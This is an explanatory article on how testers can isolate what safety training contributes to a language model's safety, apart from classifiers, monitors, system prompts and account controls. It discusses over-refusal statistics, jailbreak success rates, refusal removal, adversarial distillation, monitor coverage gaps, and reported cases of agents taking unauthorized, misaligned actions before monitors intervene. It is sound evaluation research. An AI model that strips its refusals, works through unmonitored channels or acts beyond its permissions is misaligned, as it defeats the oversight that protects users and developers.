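# How to measure what safety training alone contributes to an AI model's safety

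## The layers that make a deployed model safe, and why testers separate them

Safety training is the part of a language model's training meant to make the model itself decline harmful requests or handle them safely. It is one of several protections in an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company that runs the assistant also adds external safeguards: classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds), live monitors, and controls on who can have an account. It usually adds a system prompt too, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation and may include safety rules. Users encounter all of these layers together as a single product.

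To measure what safety training contributes, testers have to separate it from the deployed product's other safeguards. Developers already distinguish safeguards in the model from those in the product around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, divides the company's measures for a coding agent into model-level ones, such as specialized safety training, and product-level ones, such as confining the agent to a closed environment and limiting its network access. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards more finely into model-level safeguards; system-level safeguards, such as real-time monitors; access safeguards, which determine who gets which version; and maintenance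 safeguards, such as the rapid repair of newly found weaknesses.

### One request, from account check to later review

Suppose someone asks an assistant to write a working attack on someone else's server software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in some detail the layers of safeguards that would apply to such a request. Astra has unusually many layers because it is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability in its own risk framework.

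The first layer is the account. A vetted security researcher may get more latitude than the general public, and an account that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk gets less. The stricter treatment depends partly on training, because OpenAI taught Astra a second, more conservative refusal boundary that the company can enable for higher-risk accounts. An account control can therefore change what the model itself refuses, so the layers are not fully separate.

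Then the classifiers check the message. In Astra, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and, if so, passes it to a slower monitor model that can block the response. Anthropic handles flagged requests differently in its widely available model, Claude Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable's classifiers block a request for cybersecurity reasons, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This is called fallback.

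If the request gets past the input check, the model receives it together with the system prompt, which can measurably change how the model responds. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

The safety training comes into play only at this point. The model may decline, give some permissible help and leave out the harmful part, or comply. Further classifiers may run while it writes. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes to produce each word. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text going to the user, and a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it resume. The last layer is review after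 the model has answered. An account that keeps reaching the monitors' risk thresholds may face closer automated or human review, and OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban it.

The order varies from product to product, and several of these checks run at the same time. The user can see little of this, which matters for measurement. The person in the example did not get a working attack, but a classifier may have stopped the request, the model may have refused it, or the model may have complied and a monitor cut the answer off. With fallback, a different model may have written the entire reply. These cases can look much the same from outside, but they imply very different things about the training. For Astra, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations (firms that attack a system to find its weaknesses) a special interface with feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack.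 The company says this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would have.

Product-level results can hide large differences between models. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of harmful requests, filters catch a share *f*, and the two fail independently. The share that gets through is then (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*). In a hypothetical product whose model refuses 90% of harmful requests and whose filters catch 50%, 5% get through. The same share gets through if the model refuses 50% and the filters catch 90%. A tester who sees only the finished products will call them equally safe, but with the filters off, the first lets through 10% of harmful requests and the second 50%.

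Assuming that the layers fail independently is also optimistic. If everything that slips past the stronger layer would also have slipped past the weaker one, the weaker layer adds nothing, and both products let through 10%. OpenAI is aware of this problem and trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

### Versions of the model

A model is trained in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The resulting base model can continue a passage but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Instruction training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Safety training teaches it which instructions to decline, and how to decline them while remaining useful. In practice, the stages are less distinct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) traces the model's better behaviour to work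 ranging from interventions in pretraining to more careful grading during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, so safety training may have no single starting point.

The production model is the fully trained model that the developer releases. Unless the text says otherwise, the term excludes the model's external safeguards. The helpful-only model is a version of the same model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers make it for testing, mostly of dangerous capabilities. A snapshot is a saved copy of the model from one point in its training. The right model to compare with the production model depends on the tester's question, and it is easy to choose the wrong one.

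Labels in published results can also be misread. In one set of Astra's workplace tests, OpenAI uses the heading "Base Model" for fully trained models running without a certain policy in their instructions. A reader who thought these models were only pretrained would credit the policy with the effects of the entire training process.

### What testers count

A refusal declines a request. A safe completion gives permissible help while leaving out the harmful part, as when a model explains how to patch a flaw without writing the attack. Not all published metrics distinguish the two. OpenAI's "safe completion rate" is the share of responses and actions that its policies do not disallow, so a flat refusal presumably counts too.

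The harmful-completion rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive usable harmful help. Developers tend to publish the share that do not, which makes large changes look small. In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card*, the rate of harmless responses to violating requests rises from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. This means the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

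Those requests were mostly plain ones. For deliberate attempts to get past a safeguard, testers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The layer under attack matters just as much. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for the model without its production safeguards. Customers of the older product would have gotten forbidden help in fewer than 41% of such attempts, because the classifiers around the model would have stopped some of them.

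A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all of these measures, so testers also count wrongful refusals of harmless requests, which developers call over-refusals. Any safety score published without that count is nearly impossible to interpret. OpenAI reported both for Astra in biology, measuring the model's own responses without the monitors. On the most severe requests, Astra scored 0.998 for safety, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means failures fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. On benign requests, the score for not refusing wrongly fell from 0.989 to 0.978, which means wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. That looks like a good trade, but harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones in ordinary traffic, so the increase in wrongful refusals affects many more people.

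A model's over-refusal rate can change how its refusal score should be read. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper relative of Astra, withstands jailbreaks far better than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more often. In both cases, a tester couldn't tell from the refusal score alone whether training had taught the model to recognise harm or only to refuse more.

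Tests for wrongful refusals can also mix the effects of training with those of other safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test counts outright blocks together with the model's own evasive answers, so it is a fair measure of what a biologist would experience but doesn't show how much of the change training caused.

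### Willingness and ability

A model's willingness to help with something harmful is separate from its ability to do so. Willingness here means how the model tends to respond and doesn't imply an inner wish. One model may refuse to design a dangerous experiment that it could design very well, while another may agree and produce nonsense. Both would get a low harmful-completion rate if the graders count only usable help, but only the first becomes dangerous as soon as someone gets around its refusals.

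OpenAI offers vetted defenders a more permissive form of access called Daybreak Blue. When asked to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Astra had the ability in both cases, and the lower figure reflects what the standard configuration permits. The two figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the difference came from trained refusals and how much from the monitors.

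Willingness and capability need different tests. A test of willingness sends harmful requests to the production model and counts how often it complies. A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to remove the effect of willingness, often by using a helpful-only model, and then measures how well the model performs. OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only model for the most sensitive areas of biology because it has trained its released models to refuse much of that work.

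Testing a helpful-only model removes refusals as a source of doubt about the result, but other sources remain. When Anthropic ran the helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 through an evaluation of influence campaigns, the score fell within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models) and the targets of the manipulation were simulated people.

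### Why the training needs a measurement of its own

When deciding whether to launch a particular service, it is largely right to judge the safety of the whole product, since customers of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic use the product rather than the bare model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accepts attacks on all the safeguards combined as evidence, alongside attacks on individual components. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips past one layer, because it supposes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. But the combined result applies only to that combination of safeguards, and there are three practical reasons to expect the combination to change.

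A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and anyone with a copy can run the model with no classifier, no monitor and no account to suspend. Some developers publish their weights, and others face the risk of theft. The AI Security Institute considers system-level, access and maintenance safeguards largely infeasible once weights are public. Safety training remains in the copied weights, but it offers weak protection because users can remove refusals by further training. It is lost entirely when someone copies a model's skills instead of its weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how an outsider can train a second model on the first one's answers, so that the second acquires advanced capabilities without the safeguards.

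Filters differ even within one company's own services. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, and Help Net Security reports that Fable has the stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A Mythos customer can therefore learn little from a safety figure measured on Fable with its classifiers on. Coverage can also differ for technical reasons. OpenAI built a monitor that watches Astra for unauthorized actions, but does not apply it in one of its older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. The monitor does check certain requests through a newer interface, but these carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system cannot reconstruct the conversation or pause it automatically.

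Filters sometimes fail, and their owners sometimes loosen them. Every classifier that blocks dangerous work also blocks some legitimate work, which creates steady pressure to make it less sensitive. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports the company's view that the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, but if it isn't, some requests that the classifiers used to stop now reach the model, and the outcome depends on its training. Astra's much more extensive safeguards have also failed in testing. When OpenAI tested the model together with its safeguards, it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it had to add further mitigations.

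## Choosing the comparison that isolates safety training

A tester can measure what safety training contributes by running the same requests through two configurations that differ only in that training and subtracting one score from the other. If a model completes 10% of a set of harmful requests, and an otherwise identical model without the training completes 95%, the training reduces completions by 85 percentage points on that set. The second model is hard to find because developers don't normally have a copy of a released model that lacks only its safety training. The tester has to choose or build a stand-in, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

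### Candidate baselines

The helpful-only model is the natural stand-in for a model without safety training. It follows instructions about as well as the production model does, so if the production model gives less help with harmful requests, the likely reason is that it declines them, not that it misunderstands them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) say that such a model should refuse nothing and should be at least as capable as the released model wherever refusals play no part. They also point out that developers may train a model to help and to refuse at the same time. In that case, no earlier helpful-only version exists, and the developer has to make one specially.

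The result depends on how the developer makes the comparison model. The developer can repeat the later training without the refusal examples, or remove the refusals from the finished model, but removing them can leave some of the model's learned caution in place. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), researchers removed refusals from models that had learned safety from different mixtures of training data. Little of the safety survived in models that had learned it from one kind of data, such as refusal examples alone, and more survived in models that had learned it from several. Any caution that survives is present in both models being compared, so the difference between them understates what the training contributed.

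Removing refusals can also damage the model. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), removal methods differ in how well they preserve the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions. A damaged baseline gives less usable harmful help, which again makes the training look less useful. Safety training can also look more useful than it is, if the developer trains the helpful-only model to comply more readily than it would have with no safety training. A tester should therefore ask how the developer made the baseline and check that it matches the production model on harmless tasks.

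Comparing the production model with its base model does not isolate safety training, because the production model has also had instruction training and the difference includes the effects of both. A base model given a harmful request may continue with similar questions or drift off topic, and a grader who counts only usable help as harmful will record the response as harmless.

Base models also refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a set of base models refused 48% of them, against 90% for chat models, while both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests. A tester who took the base model as the starting point would credit later training with 42 percentage points of refusal, less than half of the chat models' rate. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal rates of 15% to 48% among models that had only been pretrained. It isn't clear how much of this refusal comes from training on ordinary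 text. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* suspected that some models released as "base" were not really base models, and one pointed out that Qwen2's developers had used instruction data and the output of an earlier Qwen model in its training.

Some researchers build safety into pretraining, and comparing a trained model with its base model misses that contribution. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared base models before any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to pretraining, so the omission could also matter for commercial models.

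In principle, the best comparison is between two models trained from the same starting point, one with the safety data and one without. OpenAI came close to this when it tested safe completions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining text and amount of safety training. They trained one to refuse and the other to give whatever help the policy allowed. The second was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The researchers also compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but these differed in architecture, data and general ability, so they call that comparison "not as clean an ablation" (an ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see its effect). Both models in the matched pair had safety training,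 so the result shows the value of switching methods but not how a model with no safety training would have done.

Most of these experiments use small models, presumably because training a large model twice is expensive. The measured effect of safety data also depends on what else is in the training mixture. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models trained on safety examples with and without 100 benign examples. Without the benign examples, attacks succeeded only 1.3% to 2.0% of the time, but the models wrongly refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding them raised attack success to between 4.0% and 7.3% and greatly reduced wrongful refusals. Judged by attack success alone, the safety data contributed more without the benign examples, but only because the models refused far more requests in general.

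Removing dangerous material from the training text does not produce a neutral baseline either. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) added interventions one at a time and measured attack success after a later round of harmless training on mathematics problems. Training on only the safe part of the text made the models easier to attack than training on all of it, so a developer who took the difference between filtered and unfiltered pretraining as the value of safety would have got a negative number. Adding unsafe text that the researchers had rephrased responsibly reduced attack success to 33.6%, compared with 38.8% for the raw data.

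### Two layers, four measurements

Even a perfect baseline leaves open whether the filters should be on or off during the comparison. Testers can settle this by measuring all four combinations, in what statisticians call a two-by-two design. The following harmful-completion rates are invented:

| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 95% | 8% |
| With safety training | 10% | 3% |

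Training lowers the rate by 85 percentage points with the filters off (from 95% to 10%), but by only 5 with them on (from 8% to 3%). The filters lower it by 87 points without the training and by 7 with it. A developer who adds the training first will therefore credit it with 85 of the 92 points of total reduction, while one who adds it after the filters will credit it with only 5.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way of dividing the credit. It averages what a layer adds over every order in which someone could add the layers. With two layers there are two orders:

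- training: ½ × [(95 − 10) + (8 − 3)] = 45 points
- filters: ½ × [(95 − 8) + (10 − 3)] = 47 points

The two shares add up to 92 points, the whole fall from 95% to 3%. The split is fair, but few decisions depend on the average. If a thief copies the weights, the training is the only layer left, and the relevant figure is 85 points. If a company is considering relaxing its refusals while keeping its filters, the relevant figure is 5 points. It's better to publish all four rates so readers can calculate the difference they need. This requires much more testing as layers are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Adding a system prompt as a third layer would bring the number to eight.

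Most of the fall from 85 points to 5 occurs because the filters alone cut harmful completions to 8%, leaving training little to prevent, so most of it isn't evidence that the layers duplicate each other. Training lets through 10/95 of what an unprotected model would complete, and the filters let through 8/95. If the two failed independently, the rate with both would be 95% × (10/95) × (8/95), or about 0.8%, and adding training to the filters would lower the rate by only about 7 points. Ratios show the overlap more clearly. If the layers were independent, training would cut harmful completions by the same factor with or without the filters, but here it cuts them by a factor of 9.5 without the filters and only 2.7 with them.

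The observed 3% is more than three times the rate expected if the layers failed independently, so the layers tend to fail on the same requests. The filters let through 8% of the full set but 30% of the requests that get past the training.

Training and filters can fail on the same requests even if they work in different ways. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a tenth of the requests are disguised and the rest are plain. With training alone, the model completes 55% of the disguised requests and 5% of the plain ones. With filters alone, it completes 50% and about 3%. These average out to the 10% and 8% in the table. If the layers fail independently within each group, the combined rate is still about 3%. The overlap then arises because some requests are harder for any safeguard, and a test set with more disguised requests will show more of it. Reporting the four rates separately for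 each kind of request lets a tester distinguish between these explanations.

All of this depends on the smallest number in the table, 3%. With 100 requests, 3% is three completions, and independent layers would produce that many or more in about one test in twenty. With 500 requests, it is fifteen completions, which puts the true rate at roughly 1.8% to 4.9% and makes the 0.8% expected from independent layers implausible.

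Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safeguards can depend on whether they fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it doesn't settle how a trained refusal and an external filter fail together. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested prompts designed to get past a model's own training and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of the techniques. This is more encouraging, but the attacks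 were mostly aimed at models, and an attacker who knows about the filter will target it too.

### Published comparisons, complete and incomplete

Few studies report a complete two-by-two comparison. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) does, but for two external layers around a small language model: a check on the user's input and a check on the model's output. On 400 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time with both checks off, 6.75% with only the output check, 0.25% with only the input check and 0.25% with both. The output check therefore lowered the success rate by 9.75 percentage points on its own, but not at all when the input check was also on. It may add nothing to the input check, or the input check may have left too few successful attacks for a benefit to show, since 0.25% is one prompt out of 400. The researchers say that this set of prompts mainly tests input-side defences, and they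 tested the output check separately on factual errors.

A better-known comparison, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is incomplete. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. Researchers then ran a tenth of the attackers' queries through several configurations and counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a helpful-only model. The helpful-only model gave such answers about 16% of the time and the safety-trained model about 14%. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

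Safety training lowered the attack success rate by 2 points, and adding the classifiers to the trained model lowered it by another 13.5. The comparison has no result for a helpful-only model behind the classifiers, so it is unknown what training adds once they are in place. The choice of queries matters even more. Attacks on the helpful-only model succeeded only 16% of the time, and the researchers think this is because the attackers had reworded their questions until many no longer asked for the forbidden information. The attackers had also been working against a model trained to refuse, and had probably dropped whatever wording triggered refusals. On plainly worded requests, training may well have lowered the success rate by far more than 2 points.

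A component's measured contribution can also depend on how the system handles that component's inputs once it is switched off. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway their own group had built to screen the tool calls of AI agents. One stage, a classifier, decides borderline cases. Across 25,000 prompts, switching this stage off changed 674 decisions if the system then allowed the borderline cases through, 135 if it left them unresolved (in which case it normally blocks them), and 12 if it followed its own rule for a missing classifier. When the researchers instead left the stage running and fixed its verdict at "malicious" or "benign", they found that its verdicts could change at most 152 decisions. Of the 19 layered defences they surveyed, 16 were evaluated by removing or isolating components to measure their contributions, and only one evaluation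 stated what happened to a removed component's inputs.

Comparing training with filters is also ambiguous, because removing either one changes something else. If flagged requests go to an older model, switching the filter off also changes which model answers them, and the two models have different safety training. Removing the safety training changes the answers an output filter has to check. A helpful-only model writes openly harmful answers, which are presumably easier to catch than the partly harmful ones that a model that usually declines sometimes gives. The "filters only" rate may therefore make the filters look better than they would in the real product, which could explain some of the apparent overlap between training and filters.

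### Four kinds of model at three sizes

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), published by Anthropic, is an early comparison of models with and without safety training. It covers four assistants at each of three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The plain model was a base model shown one sample conversation so that it would behave like an assistant. The prompted model was shown fourteen, all demonstrating helpful, honest and harmless conduct. The third assistant used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model wrote sixteen answers each time and a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful. The fourth was a prompted model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to get high scores from the same scoring model.

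A group of 324 crowdworkers talked to the assistants and tried to make them behave badly. The researchers assigned the models at random and didn't tell the workers which they had. Each worker rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the scoring model graded the assistant's worst answer in each conversation. The workers made 38,961 attempts, with more than a thousand for every combination of model type and size.

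By the scoring model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed no trend. The prompted models scored almost the same as the plain ones. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, though the RLHF model scored as well at 52 billion parameters. The researchers say the rejection sampling models seemed to resist attacks largely by being evasive.

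The study is useful here because rejection sampling and RLHF use the same scoring model. Rejection sampling uses it to select among the assistant's answers, while RLHF uses it to train the assistant's weights. At the largest model size, the two methods did about equally well. But the study doesn't include an RLHF model with rejection sampling added, so it can't show whether rejection sampling would still have helped after the training.

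The contrast between the plain and RLHF models doesn't measure safety training alone either, because RLHF began from the prompted model and rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness. The improvement with size also depends on a grader whose scores the RLHF models had been trained to raise. The workers' ratings don't have this problem, and they showed no clear trend with size. But those ratings are also imperfect, since reviewers who later read a sample of the conversations had low agreement on which attacks had succeeded (Fleiss's kappa was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

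The random assignment remains more useful than the numbers. Each worker attacked the model they were assigned and adapted to its answers, so none of the four types was tested on prompts written to beat another. This avoids the bias in the Constitutional Classifiers sample. However, no two models faced the same requests, so the comparison needs many attempts to average out the differences.

### Reporting results before and after mitigations

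Outside readers can't make these comparisons unless companies publish results for both versions of a model. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely did. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave dangerous-capability results only for the model with its safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version for dangerous capabilities but didn't define the term or publish matching results for the released version. OpenAI's report on o1 was the most complete, with scores for both versions. Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies report how capable a model is before any safeguards are added and how reliably the released version refuses harmful requests, because either result can mislead on its own.

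If the unprotected model has no dangerous capabilities and the released version refuses consistently, the risk is low, and even publishing the weights may be acceptable. If it has no dangerous capabilities but the released version refuses poorly, release may still be safe, but the company has learned that its methods won't be good enough for a stronger model. Testing capability alone would not have shown this. A dangerous model that refuses well may be fit for release through a controlled service, but the company has to protect the weights and be careful about letting customers train it further. If a dangerous model refuses poorly, the company needs better safeguards before any release.

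They tried the scheme on four models of the time. They measured capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, phrased mildly enough that models seldom refused them. To measure willingness, they turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 were similarly capable, answering 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with between 10% and 15%. If the limit for dangerous capability is 60% accuracy, o1 might be released through a controlled service and GPT-4o should not be released until its safeguards improve. If the limit is 80%, both are acceptable, and GPT-4o's compliance is a warning about its successors. The classification therefore depends heavily on the chosen limit. The sample is also small, since with 39 requests the difference between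 10% and 15% is two answers.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a company should test a model's refusals even when it can show that the model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. The refusal results help the company plan, since they indicate whether its methods will hold when the next model is capable. That seems right, and it has become more pressing. Astra is rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, so its developer cannot argue that it is incapable of serious harm in that field. Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that making a helpful-only version creates something worth stealing.

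This kind of reporting is not enough to measure the effect of safety training, though, because a company's "post-mitigation" model may include filters as well as training. The before-and-after comparison can then run diagonally across the two-by-two table, from 95% with neither to 3% with both. A company could publish both results in good faith even if its filters caused nearly all the improvement. To isolate the effect of training, it would also have to publish the result for the trained model with its filters off.

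### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, object to looking for safety inside a model. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email may just tell the recipient about a deadline and ask them to open a link. The malicious part is on the linked page, which the person requesting the email has no reason to show the model. The model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make the same argument about biology, where most of what an attacker would need to ask is ordinary laboratory science, and about disinformation, where true statements in a misleading context can do more damage than false ones. Because the model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad, they conclude that the main defences against misuse must be elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

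This is a serious objection to calling a model safe because it refuses 98% of a test set. It is a weaker objection to measuring the difference between two models, because both receive the same request and lack the same context. If the request is for an innocent-looking email, both will write it and the difference will correctly be zero, since safety training contributes nothing there.

Applying the result to real use is harder. Test writers have to make the harm in a request visible so that graders can mark the answers, but real attackers have every reason to hide it. Suppose safety training raises a model's safety score by 85 points on requests that look harmful but has no effect on requests that look ordinary. If half of an attacker's requests look ordinary, training raises the score against that attacker by about 42 points. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely differs between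 types of harm, such as fraud and bomb-making.

Some newer safety training depends less on judging the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues found that o3, which had been trained to refuse, could answer a technical question in neutral wording and then refuse a request for the same information when the wording sounded suspicious. It was reacting to the apparent intent, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor say a model can't know. Safe-completion training instead teaches the model to judge whether its answer would make a harmful act substantially easier, which requires knowing much less about the user. This probably explains why the gain in the matched pair came on dual-use requests. Safe-completion training doesn't help with the phishing email, where the answer is harmless too.

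Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They agree that training models to refuse requests for sexual images of children is important, because those images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say they aren't arguing that aligning models is useless. A measurement of safety training is therefore most informative when the output itself is harmful, and becomes less informative as the harm depends more on the circumstances. Testers can show this decline by reporting the difference safety training makes separately for each kind of request. Yuan and colleagues did so with about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, which they sorted into benign, dual-use and malicious. They sorted the prompts by wording alone, so a politely worded request for a phishing email would still count as benign.

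## Testing the model with filters and monitors switched off

To fill in the "filters off" column of a two-by-two comparison, a tester has to receive exactly what the model wrote. No other component may block the request, cut the answer short or pass the request to a different model. An ordinary account rarely allows this, so the tester needs the developer's cooperation and a way to check that the safeguards are off.

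### Turning the safeguards off

The tester starts by listing every external safeguard on the endpoint, the app or programming interface that will receive the test requests. For Astra, OpenAI describes misuse monitors, activation classifiers, a separate monitor for unauthorized actions by agents, and account controls. Another safeguard that is easy to miss, which OpenAI calls "safety context", combines warning signs from across a user's conversations. Activation classifiers count as external even though they read the model's internal numbers as it writes, because switching them off doesn't change the model's weights.

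The tester then needs access that disables each safeguard on the list. Programmes for trusted customers don't usually go that far. Daybreak Blue loosens OpenAI's restrictions on defensive security work but keeps the monitoring. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a wider test of advanced cyber work. Anthropic offers verified security researchers exemptions from some of its blocks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A tester who relied on either programme would measure the model together with the remaining safeguards.

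Some outside testers get more access. The AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 for misaligned behaviour with no external classifiers present. Anthropic (2026) says in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. An evaluator who gets both versions without classifiers can measure the entire filters-off column.

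The tester then checks that the safeguards are off by sending requests known to trigger them. A good trigger is a request that the filter blocks but the model would answer. If the model would refuse it anyway, a refusal doesn't show whether the filter is on or off. Suitable requests exist because developers often make their filters stricter than the model's trained refusals. OpenAI uses its monitors to restrict some dual-use work that Astra's trained refusals don't cover, such as large-scale vulnerability research by people outside its trusted-access programme. On Opus 5, Anthropic blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, even though some people have innocent reasons for them, but allows the same searches in source code. A tester could write a small practice program and ask the model to search both its source code and its compiled version for vulnerabilities. The tester should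 normally get an answer only to the source-code request when the filter is on, and to both when it is off.

One answered trigger is weak evidence that a filter is off, because a working filter also misses some. If a filter catches 80% of its triggers, a single trigger will get past it one time in five. If it misses them independently, five out of five will get past it only about three times in ten thousand (0.2⁵). Each safeguard on the list needs its own triggers, since a biology request doesn't test a cyber classifier.

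The tester should also repeat the triggers throughout the run, because account controls can start partway through. An account running a safety test sends thousands of harmful requests, so it looks just like one that OpenAI would assess as higher risk. Unless OpenAI exempts the account, the tester could measure Astra's stricter refusal boundary and report it as the standard one. Under the stricter boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that the standard one allows, so a few of those requests scattered through the run would reveal the change.

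After the main run, the tester repeats it with the safeguards on, using the same requests and settings. OpenAI has published results of this kind for a set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The external safeguard was Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before they run and can block them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that announced the model, gives these rates of misaligned outcomes:

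| | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The two models are 19.6 percentage points apart with Auto-review off and 2.5 points apart with it on, so Auto-review hides most of the difference between them. The 19.6-point gap isn't due to safety training alone, because Astra is also a more capable model with different training data.

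### Recording what ended each response

During both runs, the tester should record which component ended each response. Otherwise the tester could mistake a filter's block for a refusal by the model and credit it to the training.

| What happened | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|
| The model finished its answer | The tester can grade it as harmful help, a safe completion or a refusal |
| A filter blocked the request before the model ran | Nothing |
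| A filter cut the answer off partway | The model had begun to answer, and the tester can grade what it wrote |
| Another model answered | Nothing |
| A monitor stopped an agent during a task | The model took the actions up to that point, and what it would have done next is unknown |

An outsider can keep such a log only if the service returns the information. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's main API, the response includes what Anthropic calls a reason for the refusal, with a category. A script that only counted refusals would count these blocks as the model's own refusals. Published comparisons may contain this mistake. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science comparisons because, in its words, "they refuse the majority of questions". Fable 5 has classifiers for biology, so many of those refusals may have come from a classifier rather than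 the model's training.

OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions runs while an agent works and doesn't approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A tester who records only that the monitor stopped the task will miss these actions, so the log should include the times of both the action and the intervention.

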